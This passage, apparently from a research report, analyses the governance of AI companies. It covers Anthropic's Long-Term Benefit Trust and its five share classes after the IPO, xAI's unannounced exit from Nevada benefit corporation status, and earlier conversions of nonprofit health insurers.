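However, the certificate may not have contained the failsafe. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) examined the certificate as Anthropic had amended it the month before and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust. To convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock, they needed the trust's consent as well as their own supermajorities. Stein-Perlman had noticed something similar in 2024, but thought his reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. If that reading is right, any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

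The trust agreement may use the same percentages as the certificate. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the two documents shared "a single, harmonized set of processes" for major amendments. So 85% is a reasonable guess for the override threshold from November 2025, but outsiders could not check it. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the supermajority as unspecified.

An override in the trust agreement could also be a workaround. If stockholders with enough votes used it to replace the trustees with people they preferred, the certificate would not change, so the 75% board vote would not apply. The Class T stock would still elect four directors, but the trustees the stockholders chose would control that stock. Since the trust has no duty to make public filings, outsiders might learn of the new trustees only if someone announced them.

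### Why some lawyers prefer an override

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, think the override, which they call a "kill switch", is the best feature of the design. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. In the dispute that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

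Supporters of investors' power to remove Anthropic's trustees expect it to make the trustees more careful. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried as saying "I expect the guardians will back off" if investors strongly object. Stein-Perlman feared that outcome, so the two sides largely agree about how the trustees would behave but disagree about whether that is good.

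Fried and Reiter add that investors would be unlikely to use the override when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This is the weakest part of their case, because investors and trustees may well disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and the investors would lose money by accepting the trustees' view. Fried acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the arrangement.

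### The trust's record

The trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. It had planned to elect its first in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. In November 2024, the trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the trust to fill.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
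|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | None elected by the trust |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Matheny and Christiano left | |
| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Shah and Richard Fontaine; Bahl and Robinson left | The trust had appointed Kreps and Reed Hastings |
| 14 April 2026 | Three | Vas Narasimhan joined, giving the trust's appointees a majority |
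| 22 May 2026 | Three | Kreps resigned |
| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joined, making four | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar left, leaving three | |
| 7 October 2026 | Three | Kreps's seat still empty |
| 21 October 2026 | Chris Stubbs joined | |

*Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) dates the trust's majority to 14 April, about 17 months after the trust became entitled to it but within the four years Anthropic had promised. Reuters gives the date of Bernanke's appointment, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the last appointment.

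The trust's directors held a majority for 38 days, until Kreps resigned. That left three trust directors and three others, and the certificate gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so by 7 October, more than four months after the resignation.

Outsiders disagreed about which directors the trust had appointed. When Anthropic announced the trust's majority in April 2026, it listed all seven directors without saying who had elected each one. The trust had chosen Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, as the fourth. The October post inferred by elimination that the fourth was Chris Liddell, who had joined in February. If Fried and Reiter were right, the trust's majority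 depended on one of the executives it was supposed to oversee.

The trustees' backgrounds also changed. The first five included Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Later trustees came mostly from other fields: Fontaine from national security, Cuéllar from law and Bernanke from economics. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in 2026 that the trust seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less expertise in keeping AI systems under control. Trustees without that expertise would depend more on Anthropic's account of its models.

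Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A ban on owning stock may not be enough to keep trustees independent, because a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

The trust also receives notice of some major actions, including transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the voting stock. The notice period for such a stock transfer is five calendar days. Fried and Reiter found that the trust could not veto these transactions, although their comparison table lists a veto over changes to Anthropic's public benefit that their main text does not mention. The Swiss magazine Bilanz, in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (22 October 2026), called the trust opaque and reported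 that it could stop company decisions. Without a veto, the trust would have to act through its directors. It can apparently replace them at any time, but it had left a seat empty for months, so five days would give it very little time to do so.

There is little public evidence of what the trustees' advice has achieved. Weinberg and Pau reported that the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, for which Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Anthropic (2026) credited the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings and with advising the company's leaders, but named no decision that the advice had changed. In February 2026 the company relaxed a commitment to pause work on dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic had created the trust for roughly this kind of decision,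 so the trustees' advice on that change would be better evidence of their influence than anything in the certificate.

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust after the share sale.

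## What Anthropic's prospectus revealed and changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, 24 days after the company filed its Form S-1. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a proposed price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company sold the shares at $83. They closed at just over $97 on the first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and at $88.91 on the second.

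To sell those shares, Anthropic had to describe its governance in a registration statement. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company if that statement is materially false, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. That remedy did not apply to the company's earlier blog posts about the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A to the public.

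| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| F | One share, held by the seven co-founders' company, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
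| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | One share, held by the LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |

The name "Class N" can mislead anyone who follows both companies, because OpenAI's Foundation controls the business through its Class N stock, while Anthropic's Class N stock has no ordinary vote. Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

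General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four. The founders' 50.1% applies only to the general vote, so it can't be added to the trust's four seats. Together, though, the founders and the trust can choose every director.

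An investor who bought 20% of all Class A shares would have just under 10% of the general votes (20% of 49.9%) and no vote on the trust's four directors. Amazon, Google and a fund that Anthropic set up for public benefit hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so Class A makes up at most two-thirds. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, a fifth of Class A would cost around $200 billion. An investor with that stake still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A investors' votes would rarely change a result.

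Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported from the filing that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, these shares make up roughly 10% of the company and at least 14% of Class A. If they all vote the same way, the founders have about 57% of the general votes rather than 50.1%.

Investors lost control of one board seat in the change. Before the sale, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops, while holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Now the founders can decide all three seats. Anthropic had asked its existing stockholders in September to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, whereas public buyers could only choose whether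 to buy shares on those terms.

### What happens as founders leave

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstain, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% in favour. The Class F votes would then also split 70% to 30%, and the proposal would pass. On that question, the investor with 20% of Class A would have 20% of the effective vote instead of 10%.

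Class F expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Until then its 50.1% doesn't shrink, however few founders are left or however many new shares Anthropic issues. If each remaining founder has an equal say, the number needed to control it falls as people leave:

| Founders left in the company | Founders needed to decide the Class F vote |
|---|---|
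| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | Class F ends |

Two people could therefore end up controlling Anthropic's general vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were among the last three founders, they could control it without anyone else's agreement.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will decide the general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer of most of the Class A stock might therefore have to win several annual elections to fill the three seats that the trust doesn't control. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, which makes a quick takeover even harder.

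The trust's Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he described it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees will gain most of their independence from the founders when they may no longer be able to draw on the founders' technical knowledge.

### Overruling the trust

Before the filing, critics mainly asked how many stockholders it would take to override the trustees. The people to watch now are the founders and employees, who together can overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself, because the employees must also agree through Class E.

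Anthropic's S-1 cover limits the Class E vote to "certain limited matters", without listing them or giving the percentage of employees who must agree. It refers readers to "Description of Capital Stock" for the terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the vote as covering specified protections in the company's structure. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The 75% and 85% thresholds in the older certificate are a poor guide to the new override, since Anthropic wrote them for a structure in which outside investors' votes counted for much more.

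Giving employees a vote could protect the trust. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more about its models than outside stockholders do. Founders who wanted to remove an inconvenient trustee would have to persuade many informed people, some of whom might talk to the press.

But employees are not independent of the founders, who run the company and decide who works there. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the staff sided with him against the directors responsible for the mission. Employees also have money at stake. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported selling 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million in a Form 4, a disclosure that officers must make when they trade their company's shares. He had bought those shares under options at $1.299 each. His holdings are not typical, but employees with options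 have some of the same reasons as investors to resist a long delay to a profitable model.

In its first filing, in October, Anthropic planned to authorise Class E "upon the completion" of the offering. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) moved the authorisation to immediately before completion, when the company would also issue Class F. The covers of the amendments otherwise describe the five classes in nearly identical terms.

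Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust would lose its stock. If the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit, KSL reported. That protection is weak by itself, since Delaware law lets the directors decide how much weight to give the public benefit.

The trust's power to elect directors is also limited. In a chart based on the final prospectus, Zinner notes "an additional approval requirement for one seat" of the trust's four. Without that approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority. If the fourth seat were empty, the trust could have only as many directors as the founders, who can choose three. Before the share sale, the certificate let the chief executive break ties.

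### A "controlled company"

Nasdaq treats a listed company as controlled when one person, group or organisation holds more than half the votes for electing directors. It exempts controlled companies from its usual requirements for a majority of independent directors, an independent pay committee and independent oversight of board nominations. They must still have an independent audit committee.

Companies with this status usually have a dominant founder or a parent company. Anthropic has it because of the trust's power over the board, KSL reported. Trustees with no financial stake in the company have therefore exempted its managers from rules meant to check management. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating and governance committee.

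That seat matters more than it would elsewhere. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote but must give this committee advance notice, according to Zinner, so one of the executives the trust supervises will learn who its next members are likely to be before they take office. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, and Anthropic's original design already had the trustees consult the company. But trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they may prefer candidates the company likes if they have to work with it every year.

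The board also has a committee on safety and risk, which Nasdaq doesn't require. In October its members were two directors from outside the company, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official.

### What outsiders learned

The filing replaced a good deal of guesswork.

| Question | What the public had before | What it has now |
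|---|---|---|
| Who controls the general vote? | Press reports of a plan | The founders, with 50.1% |
| How much do Amazon and Google own? | Estimates | 14.6% and 13.4% after the sale, without votes |
| Who can overrule the trust? | An unstated supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together |
| How do trustees get their seats? | Anthropic's short summary | The voting rule, the notice to the board committee and the lack of a term limit |
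| Can trustees direct the company? | An aim of staying out of ordinary strategy | A statement that they have no authority over daily management or strategy |
| What do the largest suppliers' contracts require? | Scattered reports | Financing and chip agreements among the exhibits |
| What has the trust advised? | Very little | Still very little, since Form S-1 doesn't ask for it |

The press had reported some of this a few weeks earlier. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report on a leaked draft, gave the 50.1% figure and Dario Amodei's 2025 pay of nearly $18 million. The filing also clarified the founders' holdings. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in decades for a founder taking a company public. The filing lists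 240 million shares for him, or about 1.4%, though he may have other interests that this number leaves out.

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the S-1. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom had agreed to notes worth $42 billion to cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9% interest that accumulates instead of being paid in cash. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so a founder who gives stock to charity doesn't always give up the vote.

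A funding agreement tied to revenue can affect safety decisions even if the funder has no votes. If a delayed model causes Anthropic to miss a target, the company may lose access to money it was counting on. An outsider looking only at share classes would conclude that Google has no influence. Zinner acknowledges that there is no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic, but overseers can now ask whether any has.

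They can also see how costly a pause would be. In its first amendment, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due within twelve months of 30 September, more than the $68 billion it would take in over four quarters at the third quarter's level of revenue. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to cover those payments for some time, but it cannot stop selling its models for long.

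Anthropic's suppliers increased their holdings alongside the public sale, when Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N stock. They had already promised part of this money. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced its remaining conditional financing from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to receive those sums, which removes some of the pressure that the contracts could have created.

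Outsiders still have to do a lot of cross-checking between these documents. One exhibit caps Amazon's stake at 12%, according to Rijo, while the final prospectus puts its holding at 14.6%. The cap presumably measures something other than Amazon's share of all outstanding stock. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the trustees may do also has to check the trust agreement and the certificate, because the prospectus only summarises them.

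### The limits of securities disclosure

Anthropic wrote the S-1 for prospective investors, which affects what it contains. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to give up money for safety. He wrote that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The first amendment to the S-1 added text on AI safety, so the filing process may have prompted more disclosure. Outsiders cannot tell whether SEC staff asked for the change until at least mid-December, because the SEC publishes its staff's letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after an offering takes effect.

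The liability is similarly limited. Investors can recover losses if a false statement about the trust inflated the share price, but someone harmed by an unsafe model can't recover under the same law. A false statement that didn't affect the price would cost Anthropic little.

Listing did strengthen another check by lowering the stake that stockholders need to sue over the balancing duty. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the 2% required before listing was $30 billion of stock. Now $2 million of stock is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the second day's closing price. Pension funds and many wealthy individuals could meet that threshold, though the directors would still face a lenient standard under Delaware's statute.

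Anthropic must now also report when a director joins or leaves, normally within four business days, and disclose any arrangement under which someone else selected a new director. Before the filing, observers had disagreed about which directors the trust had chosen, and these disclosures should prevent such disagreements about future directors. Because trustees are not directors of Anthropic, a change of trustees would not clearly require a report unless it amounted to a change in control of the company.

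Anthropic has published some information that securities law doesn't require. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, more often than Delaware requires. The report ends with about two pages of commentary from the LTBT, a rare chance to hear from the trustees directly. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment. Overseers could better judge whether the trust works if they had a record of any disagreements between the trustees and management.

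### Does founder control protect the mission?

In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the governance scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. Outside investors can apply very little pressure through votes. They cannot pass a general resolution that the founders oppose, and Amazon and Google, which together hold 28% of the company, have no ordinary votes. Anthropic argues in the filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

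The design has an advantage over the usual form of founder control, in which founders with supervoting shares normally have to keep much of their stock to stay in charge. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all of theirs, because the Class F share carries the votes and has no financial value. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This makes it easier to believe that they want control for the sake of the mission and not to protect a fortune. But a founder with 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, would still have about $4 billion in the company after giving away 80%.

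Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may therefore have little reason to object, but these returns are not evidence that founders keep their promises to the public.

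The argument against the new structure is that it protects the trust from investors by giving more power to the founders, who are the managers the trust was set up to check. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board.

It also undercuts Fried and Reiter's argument for an override, because they assumed investors would hold the power to remove trustees. When founders and employees hold that power, trustees have to worry about offending management instead. Fried's prediction that trustees would back down in a serious dispute may still hold, but they would be backing down to executives rather than investors.

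Suppose the trustees believe that a new model is too dangerous and want Anthropic to delay it for six months. They cannot order a delay, because they have no authority over management or strategy. They can advise a delay, and the four directors they elected can vote for one. If all four agree, they outvote the other three. If one refuses, the trust can replace that director, subject to the extra approval if that director holds the restricted seat. The founders could then ask the staff to help them overrule the trust.

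The public would probably learn within days that Anthropic had replaced a director. The company would not have to publish the trustees' advice or disclose that the dispute was about a dangerous model, unless it considered those facts material to investors. The employees whose votes could decide the outcome would know much more, and so would the founders asking for those votes.

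## xAI's unannounced exit from public benefit status

xAI had a much simpler mission lock than OpenAI or Anthropic, with no charity or trust above the company. A statement in its articles of incorporation made it a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the Delaware PBC. It dropped that status in May 2024, and CNBC reported the change in August 2025, about 15 months later.

### A change nobody had to announce

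Musk's company registered in Nevada as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal. The Decoder reported that the company's purpose as a benefit corporation was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment". Those words come from Nevada's statutory definition of "general public benefit". Delaware requires a benefit corporation to name a specific benefit. Nevada makes this optional, and the purpose The Decoder quoted mentions neither AI nor safety.

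*xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, an article in the trade publication MediaPost that relays CNBC's report, dates the exit using records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Musk was already in litigation with OpenAI by then, in a case that preceded his federal lawsuit. On 5 May 2025, a year after the exit, Fortune (2025) still named xAI and Anthropic as AI companies that had chosen to incorporate as PBCs. xAI had done so, but a reader would have assumed that it was still a PBC.

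Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, a company gives up benefit corporation status by deleting the statement of that status from its articles. The chapter doesn't require the company to announce the change or explain it to the public. Nevada requires benefit corporations to print "This entity is a benefit corporation" on their share certificates, but that informs only existing shareholders. MediaPost's account doesn't suggest that xAI broke any of these rules.

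The amendment was in a public register, so an outsider who suspected a change could have found it. But the register's summary page would probably not have raised that suspicion. In April 2023 it listed X.AI Corp. as a "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter that governs ordinary Nevada corporations. Benefit corporations also form under that chapter and then opt into chapter 78B, so the label would have been accurate both before and after the exit. The company's name did not show its benefit status either, whereas OpenAI Group PBC would presumably have to change its name if it gave up that status.

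Nobody could have spotted xAI's exit by checking a public list of benefit corporations, either. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, identified 16 states, including Nevada and Delaware, that have benefit corporations or similar companies but for which its researchers could find no comprehensive public list of them. The researchers could verify public data in only 13 jurisdictions, which together had close to 7,000 benefit corporations.

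### The vote to leave

Nevada makes it fairly difficult to leave public benefit status. Holders of at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of stock must approve, including classes that normally can't vote. Delaware now requires only a majority of the stock entitled to vote, unless the company's certificate requires more.

Suppose a company has 90 million voting common shares and 9 million non-voting preferred shares. In Nevada, investors with just over 3 million preferred shares, about 3% of the company, could block an exit from public benefit status. In Delaware, holders of just over 45 million common shares could approve the exit, and the preferred stockholders would normally have no vote.

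When Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, it required approval from 90% of every class of stock, voting or not, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's client note *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The state relaxed the rule in 2015, partly because companies might struggle to win such a large vote, and in 2020 it replaced a two-thirds requirement with a simple majority. The same thresholds applied to joining and leaving, so each change made it easier both to become a PBC and to stop being one.

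A company can write terms into its own certificate that make its public benefit commitment harder to change. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that some listed PBCs had done this and others had not. OpenAI Group PBC, for example, needs the OpenAI Foundation's consent to change its mission clause.

If xAI followed the statute, its investors approved the exit by the supermajority Nevada requires. But they were poorly placed to protect the public's interest, since they stood to gain if the company had fewer obligations to others. A supermajority vote can stop founders from dropping a mission that investors want to keep, but it offers little protection when both groups want to drop it.

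### What benefit corporations must report

Nevada and Delaware also differ in what they require a company to disclose while it has public benefit status. Nevada's rules are in chapter 78B of its statutes, and Delaware's reporting rules are in section 366 of the Delaware Code.

| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| How often? | Every year, normally within 120 days of the end of the financial year | At least every two years |
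| Who can read it? | Stockholders, and the public on the company's website | Stockholders only, unless the certificate or bylaws provide for publication |
| What is the yardstick? | A standard written by an independent organisation | Standards the board adopts |
| What must the company admit? | Whether, in the board's opinion, it materially failed to pursue its public benefit, and how | How well it met the board's own objectives |
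| Must an outsider audit it? | No | No |
| Default vote to leave | Two-thirds of every class | A majority of the voting stock |

Nevada law would let xAI do its own yearly compliance assessment, using a standard of its choice written by an outside organisation. The Decoder mistakenly reported that an outsider would have to do the assessment. xAI could also leave financial and proprietary information out of the version it posts online, which might remove much of what an outsider would want to know about an AI developer.

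Even so, Nevada's rule is much stronger than Delaware's. B Lab, the nonprofit that promoted benefit corporation laws across the United States, thought Delaware's reporting requirements were too flexible. OpenAI must publish a yearly report only because its agreements with the attorneys general require it.

xAI's dates show how much the difference could matter. If its financial year matched the calendar year, Nevada's 120-day limit put its first report, covering 2023, at 29 April 2024, shortly before it dropped the status. A Delaware PBC founded on the same day could probably have waited until March 2025 to send its stockholders a first statement. It could have joined and left without ever producing one.

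### How many companies comply

These rules help outsiders only if companies follow them, and the best-known study found that very few did. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) searched in July 2014 for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These were the only states that had such laws before 2012 and made formation dates freely available.

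Of the 123 companies, 23 were no longer active. Of the 100 active companies, 76 had websites, which Murray searched for reports. He tried to contact the other 24, whose home states required them to give a report to anyone who asked. He made all his enquiries within a week so that word would not spread and prompt companies to write reports in a hurry. Two of the 24 replied, and both admitted they had no report. In all, 8 of the 100 active companies had produced one. Excluding the 22 that never answered raises the rate only to about 10%, well below the 30% to 60% Murray had expected.

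The sample included no Nevada or Delaware companies, and some of the companies in it were barely in business. One manager explained that hers was still "in pilot mode without revenue", although the law makes no exception for that. A company with xAI's money and lawyers would have had less excuse. But Murray also blamed weak enforcement, which does not depend on a company's size. Customers can't sue over a missing report, and most states, including Nevada, don't require companies to file reports with the government, so officials can't easily tell when one is late.

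A larger study suggests that the problem outlasted the early years. In *Benefit Corporations*, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports had either focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations or held B Lab's separate certification. The legal duty to report therefore seems to have had little effect on companies not already inclined to report.

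Such low compliance makes a missing report almost useless as a sign that a company has given up its benefit status. Suppose an outsider is 90% sure that a company is still a benefit corporation, then finds no report on its website. If 8% of benefit corporations publish reports and companies that have left the status never do, she should still be about 89% sure. If 95% published them, her confidence should fall to about 31%. By May 2025, xAI would have owed a report for 2024 if it had kept its status. If companies usually published these reports, the lack of one could have alerted journalists to the exit.

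Horton (2019) argued in *Rising to Their Full Potential* that state-by-state disclosure rules for benefit corporations are unworkable, and defended giving the SEC a role. xAI's business eventually appeared in SEC filings, but only because a much larger company bought it.

### From X to SpaceX

xAI acquired X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, then acquired the group's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal.

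If a Nevada benefit corporation merges in a way that ends its benefit status, two-thirds of every class of shareholders must approve the merger. xAI gave up that status in 2024, so it no longer needed such a vote for any merger. Its first merger came about ten months later, so avoiding the vote was probably not why xAI gave up the status.

The glossary in SpaceX's filing describes Grok, xAI's family of models, as "a core pillar of our mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe" by developing "truth-seeking" AI. This description doesn't by itself oblige directors to weigh the public's interests against profit, though investors could perhaps sue if SpaceX misled them about its plans. The filing's cover identifies SpaceX simply as a Texas corporation. It also puts Musk's expected share of the votes after the public offering at 82.4%, enough for him to choose the whole board,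 so how SpaceX pursues its mission depends largely on him.

SpaceX's IPO filing gave the public far more financial information than a Nevada benefit report would have. It showed that the combined business lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). But SpaceX groups Grok, X and its AI computing business into one segment, and a profit-and-loss account can't show whether xAI's products benefited society.

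In February 2026 xAI was facing growing regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). If xAI had remained an independent Nevada benefit corporation, its directors would have had to publish their opinion, probably by the end of April 2026, on whether it had materially failed to pursue its public benefit during 2025. They might well have decided that it had not, but critics could then have compared their explanation with regulators' findings.

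### Why outsiders missed it

Outsiders missed xAI's exit from public benefit status mainly because xAI could legally make the change without telling them, and few people had a reason to look. Complexity doesn't explain it, because in May 2024 the fact they needed was in one document about one company, and the mergers that made the group harder to follow came later. Secrecy doesn't explain it well either, because xAI put the amendment in a public register. There is also no sign that a regulator knew of a breach and let it pass.

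A state could easily fix this problem by requiring a company to post a notice on its website when it gives up benefit status, or by publishing an up-to-date list of the companies that have it. The Grunin Center recommends searchable public datasets, and Oregon already maintains one that makes its benefit companies easy to identify. If Nevada had a list like that, a reporter checking xAI's status in May 2025 could have found the answer in minutes.

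xAI's case alone can't show that complexity is harmless. It is also an imperfect test, because xAI's public purpose was so general that few people may have relied on it or cared whether the company kept it. A more specific promise about AI safety might have attracted people who would have checked the register.

A simple structure can also leave a company with fewer overseers. OpenAI's charity made its structure more complicated, but it also put charitable assets at stake when OpenAI planned to end the charity's control. That gave two attorneys general a reason to examine the restructuring before it happened. xAI had no charity, and chapter 78B gives Nevada's attorney general no role in enforcing a benefit corporation's purpose. Only the company, its directors, sufficiently large stockholders and anyone the company authorises may sue to enforce that purpose.

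## Conversions of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals

American regulators had handled many conversions before OpenAI proposed its restructuring. Hundreds of nonprofit hospitals and health plans moved to for-profit ownership from the 1980s onward, and someone had to decide what the public should get in return. The American Prospect reported that 176 nonprofit hospitals merged with or were sold to for-profit businesses in 1994, up from 18 in 1993. The article's writer helped run the west coast office of Consumers Union, which published Consumer Reports and opposed some of the biggest deals.

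Most health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which cover care from particular doctors and hospitals for a fixed fee, began as nonprofits. A 1973 federal law gave start-up grants only to nonprofit HMOs, and states at first banned for-profit ones. By the mid-1980s every state except Minnesota had lifted its ban. For-profit companies' share of California's HMO market rose from 16% in 1980 to 65% in 1994.

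Managers usually said they needed capital and that a nonprofit could not raise it by selling shares. They had a point, since the HMO Health Net lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash, and its chairman said he had no way to raise more. The American Prospect article questioned whether nonprofits in general were short of money, because hospitals had, if anything, built too much, and pointed instead to what insiders earned.

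Regulators set the prices of converting nonprofits far too low. PacifiCare converted in 1984 at a value of $360,000, and within a year the market valued it at $45 million. A St. Louis plan's value went from $4 million to $40 million in about a year. Some regulators had counted only tangible property, although an HMO's most valuable assets may be its name, its contracts with doctors and its list of subscribers. They could make this mistake without anyone hiding anything from them.

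### Health Net

Health Net, then California's second-largest HMO, applied to convert in March 1991. Its managers offered $108 million, which would go to a new health charity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*, the 32 managers would put in only $1.5 million of that. Health Net itself would pay the rest over 15 years.

Anyone could read the application at the state's Department of Corporations, but Health Net did not announce it. Details emerged about two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, and the chairman, Roger Greaves, said he regretted not announcing the application. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had produced the $108 million figure under the department's guidelines. Consumers Union called it far too low but would not give its own figure.

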